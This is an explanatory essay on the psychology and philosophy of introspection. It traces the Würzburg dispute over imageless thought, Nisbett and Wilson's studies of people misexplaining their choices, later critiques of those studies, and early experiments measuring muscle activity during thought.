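Wundt's pupil E. B. Titchener, who taught at Cornell, wrote a training manual of some 1,600 pages. In *The Schema of Introspection*, Titchener (1912) explained that the training was meant to prevent the "stimulus error", which an untrained person makes when she looks at a table and reports a table. He wanted her to describe her experience of the table, broken down into its simplest parts, such as patches of colour. He gave the example of a psychologist, a geologist, a farmer and a landscape gardener crossing the same countryside.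 Their reports would differ, but all of them could be true.

At a meeting of experimental psychologists, someone objected that observers who saw letters for a fraction of a second often reported letters that had not been there. Titchener replied that the objector had committed the stimulus error too, because the observers might have been wrong about the letters and still have described their own experience perfectly. That reply is fair, but it ruled out the most obvious way of catching an observer in a mistake.

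Titchener also wrote that introspective reports "tell us nothing of mental causation", which psychologists have to infer. He would have accepted the tenant's description of how the room looked to her, and perhaps of the feeling that went with it, but he would have treated her explanation, "I took it because of the light", as a theory.

### A question, an answer and a report at Würzburg

From 1901, a group at the University of Würzburg led by Oswald Külpe, another of Wundt's pupils, used introspection to study the kind of thinking that Wundt considered beyond its reach. An observer would carry out a small task and then describe everything that had gone through his mind. Most of the observers were psychologists, including Külpe, who spent many hours in the role.

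August Messer's experiments of 1906 show how this worked. Messer had six observers and fourteen kinds of task, which included saying the first word that came to mind, naming something of the same kind as the object on the card, and comparing two famous men. On one trial, Külpe saw the word "horse-fly" on a card and said "dragon-fly" 826 milliseconds later, as measured by a clock with a voice-activated switch. He then reported that the wider idea of vermin had been clearly present to him before he answered, but he did not describe it as a picture or as a word.

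Another observer, Dürr, saw the word "angle" and answered "corner". He said his thoughts had been heading for the rule that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, but had not got there. So he apparently had a whole proposition in mind without saying it to himself. At other times the observers reported mental pictures. When Dürr had to name something of the same kind as a cellar, he pictured a sketchy house with a cellar and upper floors, but couldn't find the word for the upper part.

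The group had come across thoughts like Dürr's by accident. In 1901 Mayer and Orth collected 1,224 word associations to classify them. Their observers kept mentioning experiences that were neither images nor acts of will, which Mayer and Orth called "states of consciousness". Karl Marbe looked for what in the mind turns an experience into a judgment. He had trained observers make very simple judgments while comparing weights, doing sums and translating Latin. They judged easily, but he found nothing in their reports that was present in every judgment and could explain what made it a judgment. This result is surprising for anyone who thinks that "I think he is wrong" describes an inner state of judging.

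Narziss Ach used even simpler tasks. In one, an observer held down a key and let go when a white card appeared. At first he was aware, without words or pictures, that a card was coming and that he had to react to it. With practice this awareness faded, and sometimes he could report almost nothing, but he still did as Ach had asked, so the instruction was evidently still guiding him. If so, something can direct what people do without appearing in their account of it, even when they try hard to leave nothing out.

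### The dispute over thought without images

Aristotle held that nobody thinks without images, and Titchener believed that experience consists of sensations, images and feelings. If the Würzburg observers were right, experience also includes something else, which Karl Bühler, the last of the group, called a new mental category.

Titchener's own reports were very different. He said that even the idea of meaning came to him as a picture of the blue-grey tip of a scoop digging into something dark. At Cornell, his student Helen Clarke had observers examine these supposedly imageless states, and in 1911 she concluded that they broke down into sensations and images, many of them faint. Titchener thought that the Germans had made a version of the stimulus error by reporting what their thoughts were about instead of describing the experience of having them, as when Dürr mentioned the angles of a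 triangle. Ach's published records also gave Titchener some support. They are full of tension in the brow, the eyes and the hand, and a Cornell observer could suspect that careful analysis would show the rest to be similar sensations.

Ach agreed that the tension was there, but thought it could not account for everything the observer knew, such as where the card would appear, roughly when, and what to do about it. And if Cornell taught people to break every experience down into sensations, it is not surprising that they reported sensations. Training may have shaped the Würzburg reports too. Ach questioned his observers throughout, partly to educate them in self-observation, but left most of the questions out of the published records, so nobody can now tell how far he led them.

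To settle the matter, someone would have had to find out whether either group's reports tracked the presence of images, which means estimating

P(reports an image | image) − P(reports an image | no image).

An experimenter can easily check reports about lights or weights, because he controls them and can see whether the reports change accordingly. With thoughts, he would first have had to sort those with images from those without, and he could sort them only by the reports in dispute. Each side could also blame the other's results on poor observation or bad training. Both may even have been right about themselves. Ach noticed large differences between his own observers, and suspected that he thought without images partly because he had spent so long studying such thoughts.

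### How far the dispute explains the decline

Textbooks often say that psychology began with introspection and ran into this quarrel until behaviourists rescued it. Scharff (2010), in *Mill versus Comte on Interior Observation*, calls this an "official history". In it, Wundt, Brentano, James and Titchener all defend the method, but they were defending rather different things. Alan Costall has argued that introspection played a fairly small part even in Wundt's work, compared with measurements such as reaction times, and that psychologists never stopped using it when it was convenient.

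The quarrel damaged introspection. Introspectionists had similar trouble agreeing about emotion and attention, and the behaviourists used these disagreements against them. But psychologists had known about the weaknesses of introspection since at least James's time and had kept using it, so the weaknesses alone can't explain why many gave it up in the 1910s and 1920s. The behaviourists also promised a useful way to change what people do. The Würzburg group broke up because Külpe took a chair in Bonn in 1909 and became interested in other things.

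The move away from introspection often changed the study of the senses only slightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how experimenters who had once said "tell me if you experience a flash" began to say "tell me if the light flashes". They also kept much of the introspectionists' findings on colour and on the faintest stimuli people can detect. Introspection worked best when experimenters could vary a stimulus and compare reports, and worst when they had only the reports.

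### An inner sense

The philosopher David Armstrong developed the idea that people detect their own mental states, describing introspection in 1968 as a "self-scanning process in the brain". On his account, a pain is one state and awareness of it is another, which the pain normally causes. This answers Comte's objection, since one part of the brain can monitor another. It also makes introspection fallible, because a cause can fail to have its usual effect. A person might have a pain without being aware of it, or seem to be aware of one that isn't there.

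Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed a simple mechanism for knowing one's own beliefs and desires. Suppose a woman wants her father to fly to Hong Kong on Sunday. The mechanism copies the content of the desire, "my father flies to Hong Kong on Sunday", puts "I desire that" in front of it, and stores the result among her beliefs. Alvin Goldman objected that this leaves out the hard part, which is how the mechanism identifies the state as a desire rather than a belief, or how strong it is. On his account, she attends to the state and recognises its general type, much as she might recognise an animal as a dog. She then reuses its content, since she could not have a ready-made category for every possible thought about her father.

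Nichols and Stich also offered some evidence that monitoring oneself and understanding others are separate abilities. They argued that autistic people often do badly on tests of what someone else believes but describe their own states well, for instance in autobiographies, while people with schizophrenia show roughly the reverse. If this were clearly true, it would count heavily against the view that people explain themselves the way they explain strangers. But autobiographers have had years to think about themselves and to learn how others describe their lives, so their books are weak evidence of direct monitoring.

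These theories would explain tracking rather well, because a change in the state would normally change what the speaker says about it. They do not obviously explain how people could know what caused their behaviour. The tenant might learn through Goldman's mechanism that she wants a bright flat and how much she wants it. But to learn that this desire, and not her tiredness, made her sign the lease, she would also have to detect a connection between states, and few philosophers now claim that people have any special ability to do that.

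### Sampling single moments

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, tried to make introspection more reliable by limiting what participants report. They carry a beeper as they go about their day. It sounds unexpectedly, and they note whatever they were experiencing at that moment, then later describe it in an interview. Hurlburt does not ask what caused the experience or whether it was typical of them.

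The beeper deals with Comte's worry, since people can't prepare to watch themselves at a moment they can't predict. Hurlburt also points out that Nisbett and Wilson, despite their scepticism, said people might report accurately if researchers interrupted a process as it happened, told them to pay attention to it and coached them, all of which his method does.

Hurlburt's participants sometimes needed half an hour to describe a single second. They often reported several things at once, such as a picture together with some words. Some were aware of the rhythm of a sentence but not its sounds, or saw words in their minds that differed from the ones they were silently saying. He concluded that people who think aloud, as Ericsson and Simon recommend, can give only a thin account of their experience. Participants have also described definite thoughts without words or images, which he calls "unsymbolized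 thinking". These sound much like Dürr's unfinished thought about the triangle.

Such reports give Würzburg some support, since they come from people with no stake in the old quarrel. But Hurlburt has no more of an independent check on them than Külpe had. A participant who spends half an hour describing one second could easily add details without noticing as she searches for the right description. The beeper makes the memory fresh, but it doesn't let researchers tell which parts of the description came from the memory and which from the interview.

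### Looking at the sky

Gareth Evans instead questioned whether people look inward at all. He noted that people answer "Do you think there will be a third world war?" by considering the same things they would consider to answer "Will there be a third world war?" Similarly, someone asked whether she thinks it will rain looks at the sky rather than searching her mind for a belief about rain.

The philosopher Alex Byrne turned this into a rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

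If p, believe that you believe that p.

The rule works even though plenty of things are true that nobody believes, because she can only apply it once she has concluded that it will rain, and by then she does believe it. Her report "I think it will rain" is therefore correct even if the afternoon turns out dry. She also has an advantage over her friends, who would learn nothing about what she thinks by looking at the same sky.

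For beliefs like this one, Evans seems to be right that she attends to the weather rather than to her own mind. That is a problem for the view that introspection is like looking at an inner object, but less of a problem for Nichols and Stich, whose mechanism would copy "it will rain" and add "I believe that" while she noticed only the clouds. Something in her must still lead her from the weather to "I think it will rain" rather than "I hope it will rain", and Evans's observation doesn't rule out a process that detects which state she is in.

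His method also has limits. Suppose she hasn't thought about the weather all day and looks up only when someone asks. "I think it will rain" is now true, but she has only just made up her mind, and to know what she thought when she left her umbrella at home, she has to remember. The woman on the bus can't find her tune by looking at the world around her, and the people who multiplied 17 by 6 can't tell from the answer, 102, how they reached it. The philosopher Ned Block used blurred vision to argue that people can attend to their experience itself. When someone takes off her glasses, the clouds look blurred, and she can report the blur without thinking that the clouds have changed. So at least some reports seem to need the kind of access that introspectionists believe in.

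Evans's point matters most when people are asked to explain a belief or choice. If the woman is asked why she thinks it will rain, she will probably look at the sky again and mention the dark clouds. The clouds are a good reason to expect rain, but she may have got the idea from the forecast at breakfast, which she has since forgotten. Likewise, the tenant can say "because of the light" by thinking about the flat again, without recalling how she chose it.

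## The inference view: people explain themselves as they would explain a stranger

When the tenant explains her choice by thinking about the flat again, she is doing something her friend could also do. On the inference view, people usually explain themselves this way. The view has behaviourist roots, but it became famous mostly through Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 article, particularly a small study of stockings.

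### Bem on learning one's own attitudes

Skinner thought that adults rely on public signs, such as a cut knee, to teach children words for private events. In the 1960s the social psychologist Daryl Bem suggested that people often rely on public signs to describe their own private events too. A woman asked whether her husband likes brown bread may say, "I suppose so, he's always eating it." Her husband, asked the same question, may also base his answer on how often he eats it.

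Bem's self-perception theory holds that people learn their own attitudes and feelings partly by noticing what they do and in what circumstances. Bem limited the theory to cases where internal cues are weak or ambiguous. A man with a severe toothache, for example, can feel the pain and does not need to infer it from his behaviour.

Bem used the theory to reinterpret an experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith. After students had spent an hour on very dull tasks, the experimenters paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next student that the tasks were fun. Those who got $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who got $20. Festinger thought they felt uncomfortable about misleading someone for so little, and eased the discomfort by deciding that the tasks had not been so bad. Bem thought they had drawn the same conclusion about themselves that anyone would draw about a person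 who praises a task for a dollar. When he described the experiment to outsiders and asked them to guess a participant's opinion, their guesses showed the same pattern. Bem argued that if people's reports about themselves are no different from observers' reports, there is no need to suppose that they draw on "a fount of privileged knowledge", a line that Nisbett and Wilson quote.

The match shows that the students could have reached their answers by inference, but not that they did. Better evidence comes from people who did not seem to know that their opinion had changed. Bem and McConnell had students write essays against their own views. Those who believed they had a free choice moved towards the position in their essay, as students in such experiments usually do. But when the researchers asked them what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion.

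In 1973, Goethals and Reckman asked high school students for their opinions on 30 issues, including whether to bus children to other schools for racial integration. A week or two later, they put students into groups of three who agreed about busing, and added a fourth who was secretly working for the experimenters and argued against their view. Most of the students who had favoured busing ended up opposing it. The experimenters then asked the students to recall their original opinions, and reminded them that their answers could be checked. On average, those who had switched to opposing busing remembered having opposed it originally. They also remembered opposing it more strongly than the students who really had opposed it from the start remembered doing.

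Students who had not taken part in a discussion remembered their opinions accurately, so ordinary forgetting cannot explain why those who had taken part misremembered theirs. Someone who doesn't know that she has changed her mind can hardly say what changed it. But she may have noticed the change as it happened and forgotten it once her new opinion was established.

### What Nisbett and Wilson claimed

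Nisbett and Wilson adopted Bem's comparison between people and outside observers but applied it to causes rather than attitudes. They were less sceptical than Bem about attitudes, since they accepted that people know more about their own emotions, evaluations and plans than observers do.

In their view, people know the results of judging, choosing and solving problems, but not the processes that produce those results. A woman asked for her mother's maiden name remembers it at once, but if you ask how she came up with it, she can only say that it just came. Psychologists already accepted this about memory and perception. Extending it to choices raised a new problem, because people who can't say how they remembered a name will talk fluently about why they took a job.

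Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own responses by judging how plausible it is that one kind of thing would cause another. They may apply an explicit rule ("I stopped because the light changed"), an assumption they share with people around them, or a pattern they have noticed in themselves. If they have none of these, they may choose a cause that resembles the effect. Suppose a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, and needed private knowledge only for a quick check that his worst enemies had stayed away.

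People's theories about the causes of behaviour are often correct, but they should fail when people would not notice or think of the real cause, such as the order in which they saw things or someone's failure to greet them. People also tend to expect large effects to have large causes, so an insomniac may blame stress and overlook an overheated bedroom.

The article moves between a cautious claim and a strong one. The cautious claim is that whatever access people have to the causes of their judgments is not enough to make their reports reliable. The strong claim is that even their correct reports do not come from introspection. Many mistaken reports would support the cautious claim, but the strong claim requires evidence of where the correct reports came from, which is why observers matter so much to the argument.

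### Causes that people left out

In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a room full of poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords, and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart to reach one while holding the other. People soon found solutions, such as lengthening one with an extension cord, and each time Maier told them to do it a different way. Most could not find the hardest solution unaided. After several minutes Maier, who had been wandering around the room, casually set one of the cords moving. Typically within 45 seconds, the person tied a weight to one cord, set it swinging like a pendulum, took hold of the other cord and waited for the first to swing within reach.

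Maier immediately asked where the idea had come from. "It just dawned on me" was a typical answer. A psychology professor described thinking about crossing a river and picturing monkeys swinging from trees. With persistent questioning, slightly under a third of the participants mentioned the moving cord. Even these reports may be wrong. Maier showed some people another hint, twirling a weight on a cord, which he had found to be useless, before giving them the real one. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and that the real one had not. A weight on a cord looks more like the solution, so it seems a more plausible explanation.

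Participants in some later experiments were just as unaware of what had affected them. Nisbett and Schachter gave people a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. Some had first taken a dummy pill that would supposedly cause palpitations, trembling and butterflies in the stomach, which people usually feel when they expect a shock. The experimenters hoped that these people would blame the pill for their symptoms and so tolerate more, and they took four times the amperage that the others did. When asked why, a typical participant said he had built radios as a boy and had perhaps got used to shocks. Only 3 of 12 said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. After hearing the theory, most found it interesting and thought that other people probably reasoned that way, but said that they themselves had not.

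The participants could have been right about that, since the experimenters' theory might be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson answer that this makes no difference, because whatever went on in the participants' heads, what they had heard about the pill changed how much shock they took, and they did not mention the pill. A similar study of insomnia is weaker because the sleeping times were themselves verbal reports. People who took a supposedly stimulating pill at bedtime said they fell asleep 28% sooner than before, and they attributed this to a finished exam or a problem with a girlfriend that was clearing up.

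Nisbett and Wilson then ran a series of small studies of more ordinary judgments, with little deception. In one, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the experimenters had chosen to prompt a particular answer later. For example, students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such prompts, the average share of students giving the target answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but almost none of them mentioned a pair when explaining an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

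As with the tenants and the order of viewing, some of them were probably right, because about half of those who gave a target answer would have given it anyway.

When the experimenters asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students said they had probably had an effect. For each target word, Nisbett and Wilson compared the number of students who reported an influence with an estimate of how many the prompt had really influenced. With equal groups, this is

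awareness ratio = (number reporting an influence) / (prompted students giving the target − unprompted students giving it).

The ratio ranged from 0 to 244%. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for at least one, more than twice as many people reported an influence as the prompt had probably affected. Some of this spread must be chance, because the denominator is a difference between two small numbers. Even a ratio of 100% would not have shown awareness, because the people who reported an influence might not have been the ones the prompt affected.

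The stocking study began as a test, presented as a consumer survey, of whether smell affects how people judge clothes. Smell had no effect, but the researchers noticed that people favoured items towards the right of the display. They had asked 378 passers-by to choose the best of four different nightgowns, and another 52 to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the right-most stockings almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had played any part, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. *Stranger than Fiction*, an article on confabulation, treats the study as a classic everyday example of it.

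People can also get the direction of a cause wrong. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed students one of two interviews with the same college teacher, who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one interview and rigid and distrustful of his students in the other. Most students who saw the warm interview found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating. Both groups denied that how much they liked him had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold interview said instead that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. His mannerisms may have been worse in the cold interview, but his face and accent were the same in both.

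### Causes that people supplied

In other studies, people reported influences that seemed not to exist. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken woman accidentally drowns her baby in the bath. Some versions left out a description of the messy crib, a description of the baby, or both. The omissions made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, with average ratings within 0.1 of each other on a seven-point scale. But 86% of those who read the crib passage said it had increased the scene's impact. Two thirds of those who read the description of the baby thought it had affected them, and most of these said it had made the scene more moving.

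It is hard to know how much this shows. A reader may well have felt a pang at the description of the crib, even if the story would have upset her just as much without it. She could then report the pang accurately while mistakenly believing that the description made the story more upsetting. Asking people about one particular passage also suggests to them that it matters.

The researchers also asked 75 students to predict how much shock they would accept in an experiment. Some had read an assurance that the shocks would do "no permanent damage". The assurance did not change their predictions, though most of them believed it had.

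In another study, 90 students watched a short documentary. Some heard a power saw in the corridor, and some watched with the projector out of focus. Neither distraction affected their ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard the saw said the noise had lowered at least one rating. Only 27% of those who watched the unfocused film said the same about the focus, so most of that group were right. Nisbett and Wilson call this their only example of reasonably good accuracy. Their accuracy need not have involved introspection, because anyone who thinks a blurry picture doesn't make a film less interesting would have given the same answer.

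An unpublished study by Borgida, Nisbett and Tversky comes closest to directly testing whether self-reports track what influences people's judgments. They asked 60 students to guess how people had behaved, on average, in three experiments. Some of the students first learned what one participant had done. This information strongly influenced their guesses about some of the experiments but had no effect on their guesses about others. Yet the students reported relying on it to the same moderate degree every time.

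### Observers who made the same mistakes

To support the strong claim, Nisbett and Wilson turned to people who had not been through the experiments. Their first example was research by Latané and Darley on people who overhear what sounds like someone having an epileptic seizure in another room. The more people are listening, the less likely any one of them is to help. Latané and Darley asked their participants about this "every way we knew how: subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly", and the participants always said the others had made no difference. People who only heard the experiment described also said the others would make no difference.

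Observers also made much the same mistakes as participants in several of Nisbett and Wilson's own studies. For instance, students who had not read the description of the messy crib predicted that it would have roughly the effect that those who had read it wrongly reported. If introspection had contributed to the participants' answers, we would expect their mistakes to differ from those of people with nothing to introspect. The simplest explanation for the similarity is that both groups relied on the same theories.

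Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long application from someone who wanted to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the applicant was described as attractive, had a superb academic record, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, and said how each factor had affected each rating. Observers, who did not see the application, answered general questions, such as how much knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for her.

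The researchers averaged the answers and calculated correlations between the averages. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judgment | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

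The readers explained their ratings of intelligence very accurately, but the observers did just as well, and their guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the real effects. Everyone knows that a superb academic record suggests intelligence. For the other three ratings, readers and observers agreed about what had mattered, and both were mostly wrong.

Each of these correlations comes from only five pairs of numbers, one for each factor. With so few pairs, a correlation has to be above about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual test. The near-zero correlations in the right-hand column are therefore very uncertain.

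Averaging can also hide what individuals know. Suppose the spilled coffee makes 10 readers like the applicant two points more, because she seems human, and makes another 10 like her two points less. The average effect is zero. If every reader reports the effect on herself perfectly, the average report is also zero, and so is the guess of an observer who thinks coffee makes no difference. The observer's guess matches the average effect as well as the readers' reports do, though she is wrong about all 20 of them. But the readers can't all have been right about themselves, because their average reports would then have matched the real average effects, and for liking they did not come close.

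Smith and Miller (1978) replied in *Limits on perception of cognitive processes* that several of these studies used the wrong statistical tests. They reanalysed Nisbett and Bellows's data and found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their own mental processes. Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line vs. Memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, partly repeated the experiment and added a group who had to memorise the material. They again found no sign of access among people who were forming an impression as they read, but the result did not extend to those who were memorising. This may be because people who judge from memory have to recall the facts, and can then notice which ones they are using.

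Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, considered the comparison with observers confounded. They also thought the 1977 results could reflect demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that suggest what the researcher wants to hear. For example, being asked about a power saw may lead both participants and observers to think the saw ought to matter, and their answers would then agree for that reason.

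### How much the mistakes prove

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they mostly chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so nobody can use their results to estimate how often people misexplain themselves in daily life. They also report that most of the factors they expected to affect behaviour did not, and that many they expected to be irrelevant did, so they were no better at guessing the causes than their participants were.

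They also concede that people who named a different factor may have been right that it mattered more than the one they varied. Some of the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

Smith and Miller's more fundamental complaint was that nothing could refute the claim, because Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. One of Nisbett and Wilson's own anecdotes shows the difficulty. An acquaintance insisted he knew exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He had thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. Nisbett and Wilson replied that this was only an intermediate result, and that he had not explained how he remembered his uncle's name.

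That is a fair reply to the acquaintance, but it could be used against any report. A woman who says that she multiplied 17 by 6 by adding 60 and 42 has reported two intermediate results, and she cannot say how she knew that 6 times 10 is 60. If every step counts as a product once someone can report it, then by definition nobody can report a process. To test the distinction between process and product, researchers would have to say in advance which steps belong to the process. And when we ask how she did the calculation, we usually want to know the order of the steps.

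Smith and Miller also objected that Nisbett and Wilson defined causes in a way that put them out of the participants' reach. The effect of the crib passage on a particular reader is

effect = (her reaction with the passage) − (her reaction without it).

She reads only one version, so she has only one of these reactions and must imagine the other, as an observer would. It is therefore nearly true by definition that she must infer the size of the effect, which makes the strong claim less of a discovery. But people also ask about decisions they never made when they are outside the laboratory, as when a woman wonders whether she would have taken her job at a lower salary.

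In *When Can We Introspect Accurately About Mental Processes?*, Ronald Kellogg distinguishes the automatic, unconscious processes behind a task such as learning a new concept from those to which people deliberately pay attention. Smith and Miller likewise wanted researchers to ask when people have access to their mental processes, and to stop arguing about whether they have any.

### The stockings again

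Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, reviewed several areas of research and found little convincing evidence that unconscious factors influence decisions. They thought researchers had often tested awareness badly, for instance by asking too late or about the wrong thing. In their example, your mother told you as a child that spinach is full of iron, you now believe it is healthy, and you order it. Even if you have forgotten her remark, you can correctly explain your order by saying that spinach is healthy, because the remark is a distal cause that works only through your present belief.

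They argue, following Smith and Miller, that position was a distal cause of the stocking choices. The shoppers looked at the stockings from left to right. If each shopper compared every new pair with the one before and preferred the new one when it seemed no worse, she would end up with the last, since all four were identical. She would be choosing by quality, and position would matter only because it determined the order in which she looked.

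Taken strictly, this rule would lead every shopper to the right-most pair, and some chose the left-most. But a slightly looser version fits surprisingly well. Imagine that a shopper who can't tell two pairs apart in effect tosses a coin between her current favourite and the next pair. Her chances of finishing with each pair are

fourth: 1/2; third: 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4; second: 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8; first: 1/8.

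These imaginary shoppers choose the right-most pair four times as often as the left-most, close to the ratio in the study, though none of them prefers the right. The real shoppers may not have chosen this way, but the example shows how little we can infer about their thinking from the position effect. In later research, people sometimes favour the items at the ends of a row and sometimes avoid them, as *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions* notes.

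Suppose, then, that a shopper says "these are sheerer". They are not, but she may have chosen them because she thought they were, in which case she has reported her reason correctly. She also denies that position had any effect. Newell and Shanks think she is right about this too, and compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that person. They are right about the day, but the order of the viewings may still have made a difference. Similarly, we can believe the shopper if she means that she didn't choose the stockings for being on the right, but she is probably wrong if she means that she would have chosen the same pair wherever it lay.

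*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that sceptics about introspection have misread the study. According to the article, they ask whether people can introspect the causes of a decision process when they should ask about the process itself, and they confuse introspection with reasoning and with looking back. For example, a shopper could perhaps describe hesitating between two pairs and then settling on one, even if she had no idea why she settled as she did. The interviewer asked her only for a reason, and only after she had announced her choice.

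This is a good objection to using the stocking study as evidence that people can't introspect their decisions. It is a weaker objection to the idea that people answer "why" by reasoning, which is what Nisbett and Wilson thought the shoppers were doing. But they go beyond their evidence when they conclude from the shoppers' ignorance of one cause that people generally lack access to how they decide.

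Newell and Shanks's review also drew criticism. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agreed that poor measures of awareness had weakened the evidence for unconscious influences, but thought the review understated that evidence. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) accepted the case against an "intelligent cognitive unconscious" but worried that unwary readers would conclude that there are no unconscious influences at all. In their reply, *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, Shanks and Newell conceded that people may, after deciding, construct some of what they report, and that even a report made at the time may describe something that did not cause the decision. Nisbett and Wilson had raised much the same concern.

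### Which parts of the claim still stand

The cautious claim holds up fairly well if we restrict it to causes. People can fail to notice that something affected them seconds earlier, even when they remember seeing it, and still give a sensible explanation for what they did. Besides the stockings study, later work on choice blindness, in which people defend choices they did not make, supports this. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 review, treats the finding as established, though it applies more narrowly than Nisbett and Wilson first thought. It should not make us doubt people's reports of what they are thinking about. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* argues that many sceptics forget that Nisbett and Wilson themselves distinguished these reports from reports about causes.

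Nisbett and Wilson's stronger claim, that participants and observers would be equally accurate in general, was wrong. Newell and Shanks cite three studies from the 1980s in which people explained their own judgments better than observers did. Morris and colleagues, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, have since found such an advantage too, though they do not think it proves direct introspection. Nisbett and Wilson were right that an accurate report is not enough to show access, and they suggested a useful check for experts. A stockbroker who can say how much weight she gives to a company's earnings can also be asked how much weight the broker at the next desk gives them. If her answer about herself predicts her own decisions no better than her answer about her neighbour does, she may be reciting what both of them learned in training.

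A study of British doctors by Harries and colleagues, which Newell and Shanks describe, comes close to such a check. The doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs, such as cholesterol-lowering ones, for 130 imaginary patients. The researchers calculated from these decisions how much weight each doctor had given to 13 facts about the patients, such as age and blood pressure. Ten months later they showed each doctor 12 bar charts of these weights, one of them the doctor's own, and asked which three looked most familiar as a description of how he or she decided. The doctors included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A general theory of good prescribing would not have helped much, because the other 11 charts belonged to doctors who presumably shared it. The doctors must have known something about how they in particular prescribed, though a colleague who had seen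 enough of their prescriptions might have picked out the same chart.

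## Is thinking silent speech?

The researchers in the prescribing study could check the doctors' answers against their prescriptions. A report like "I was talking to myself" is harder to check, because nobody else can hear silent speech. But if thinking is mostly talking to oneself, as Watson proposed, people's bodies should show signs of it while they think. Experimenters have looked for such signs since the 1890s.

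Watson's version makes the riskier predictions. If people think with their muscles, the muscles should be active whenever they think, and people should think worse as they lose the use of them. Watson compared a thinker to a tennis player, who uses his whole body but would play like a novice if someone severed a few muscles in his right arm. In 1920 he proposed tying down the fingers and arms of a deaf person who signs, then giving him arithmetic to do. The psychologist Staddon reprints the passage in *Behaviorism*. Skinner's version requires only that thinking be behaviour, and he allowed that some of it might be too faint to measure. Thinking with completely still muscles would therefore refute Watson but not necessarily Skinner.

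### Muscles during thought

Edmund Jacobson, an American physiologist who had spent a year with Titchener at Cornell, trained people to relax one muscle group at a time so that any slight activity would stand out. He then attached electrodes to their right arm and sounded a buzzer as the signal to imagine bending that arm. *Task-Specificity of Muscular Responses During Motor Imagery* (Munzert and Krüger, 2018) reports that the arm muscles became active in 96% of these trials. They stayed inactive in 93% of the control trials, such as those in which people imagined bending the left foot.

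When Jacobson asked people to *picture* the arm bending, the activity appeared around their eyes and not in the arm. In a related experiment, two people who said their memories of actions were mostly visual showed arm activity in only 12 of 54 tests. People's reports of how they imagined something therefore fitted their muscle activity, which is some reason to trust such reports.

Jacobson also put electrodes on the speech muscles and asked people to multiply 11 by 19 or to think of infinity. The muscles usually became active at once and inactive again when he told people to relax, though three of his five participants showed one or two exceptions each.

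In the 1930s the psychologist Louis Max recorded muscle activity in the arms of deaf people who signed. Abstract problems produced activity in more than four fifths of his tests with deaf people, compared with about a third of those with hearing people. He also recorded from deaf people's hands as they slept, and when he woke them after a burst of activity, they usually reported a dream. These results are much what Watson would have expected.

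But muscles can be active during thought without producing it. Mental arithmetic also tenses the thigh, which presumably plays no part in the calculation. Jacobson found muscle activity in an amputee's stump when the man imagined bending his missing forearm. According to Munzert and Krüger, researchers now tend to think that the brain prepares an imagined movement but only partly blocks the commands to the muscles. The muscle activity would then be a by-product of a process in the brain.

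Jacobson's trainees reported that their images and silent speech faded as they relaxed completely, which seems to support the view that muscles are essential to thinking. However, he also noted that people who stayed in this state for long usually fell asleep, and someone trying hard to relax may simply have stopped thinking.

A better test is whether the movements match the words. In 1925 the psychologist A. M. Thorson magnified people's tongue movements as they whispered phrases or repeated them silently. Two whispers of the same phrase gave related patterns 89% of the time. When people silently repeated a phrase and their tongues moved at all, the movements were similar in only about 10% of cases. Max objected that Thorson's equipment was too crude. It may have been, but a crude instrument should distort the same movement in the same way each time, so crudeness doesn't easily explain why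 the silent repetitions differed so much from each other.

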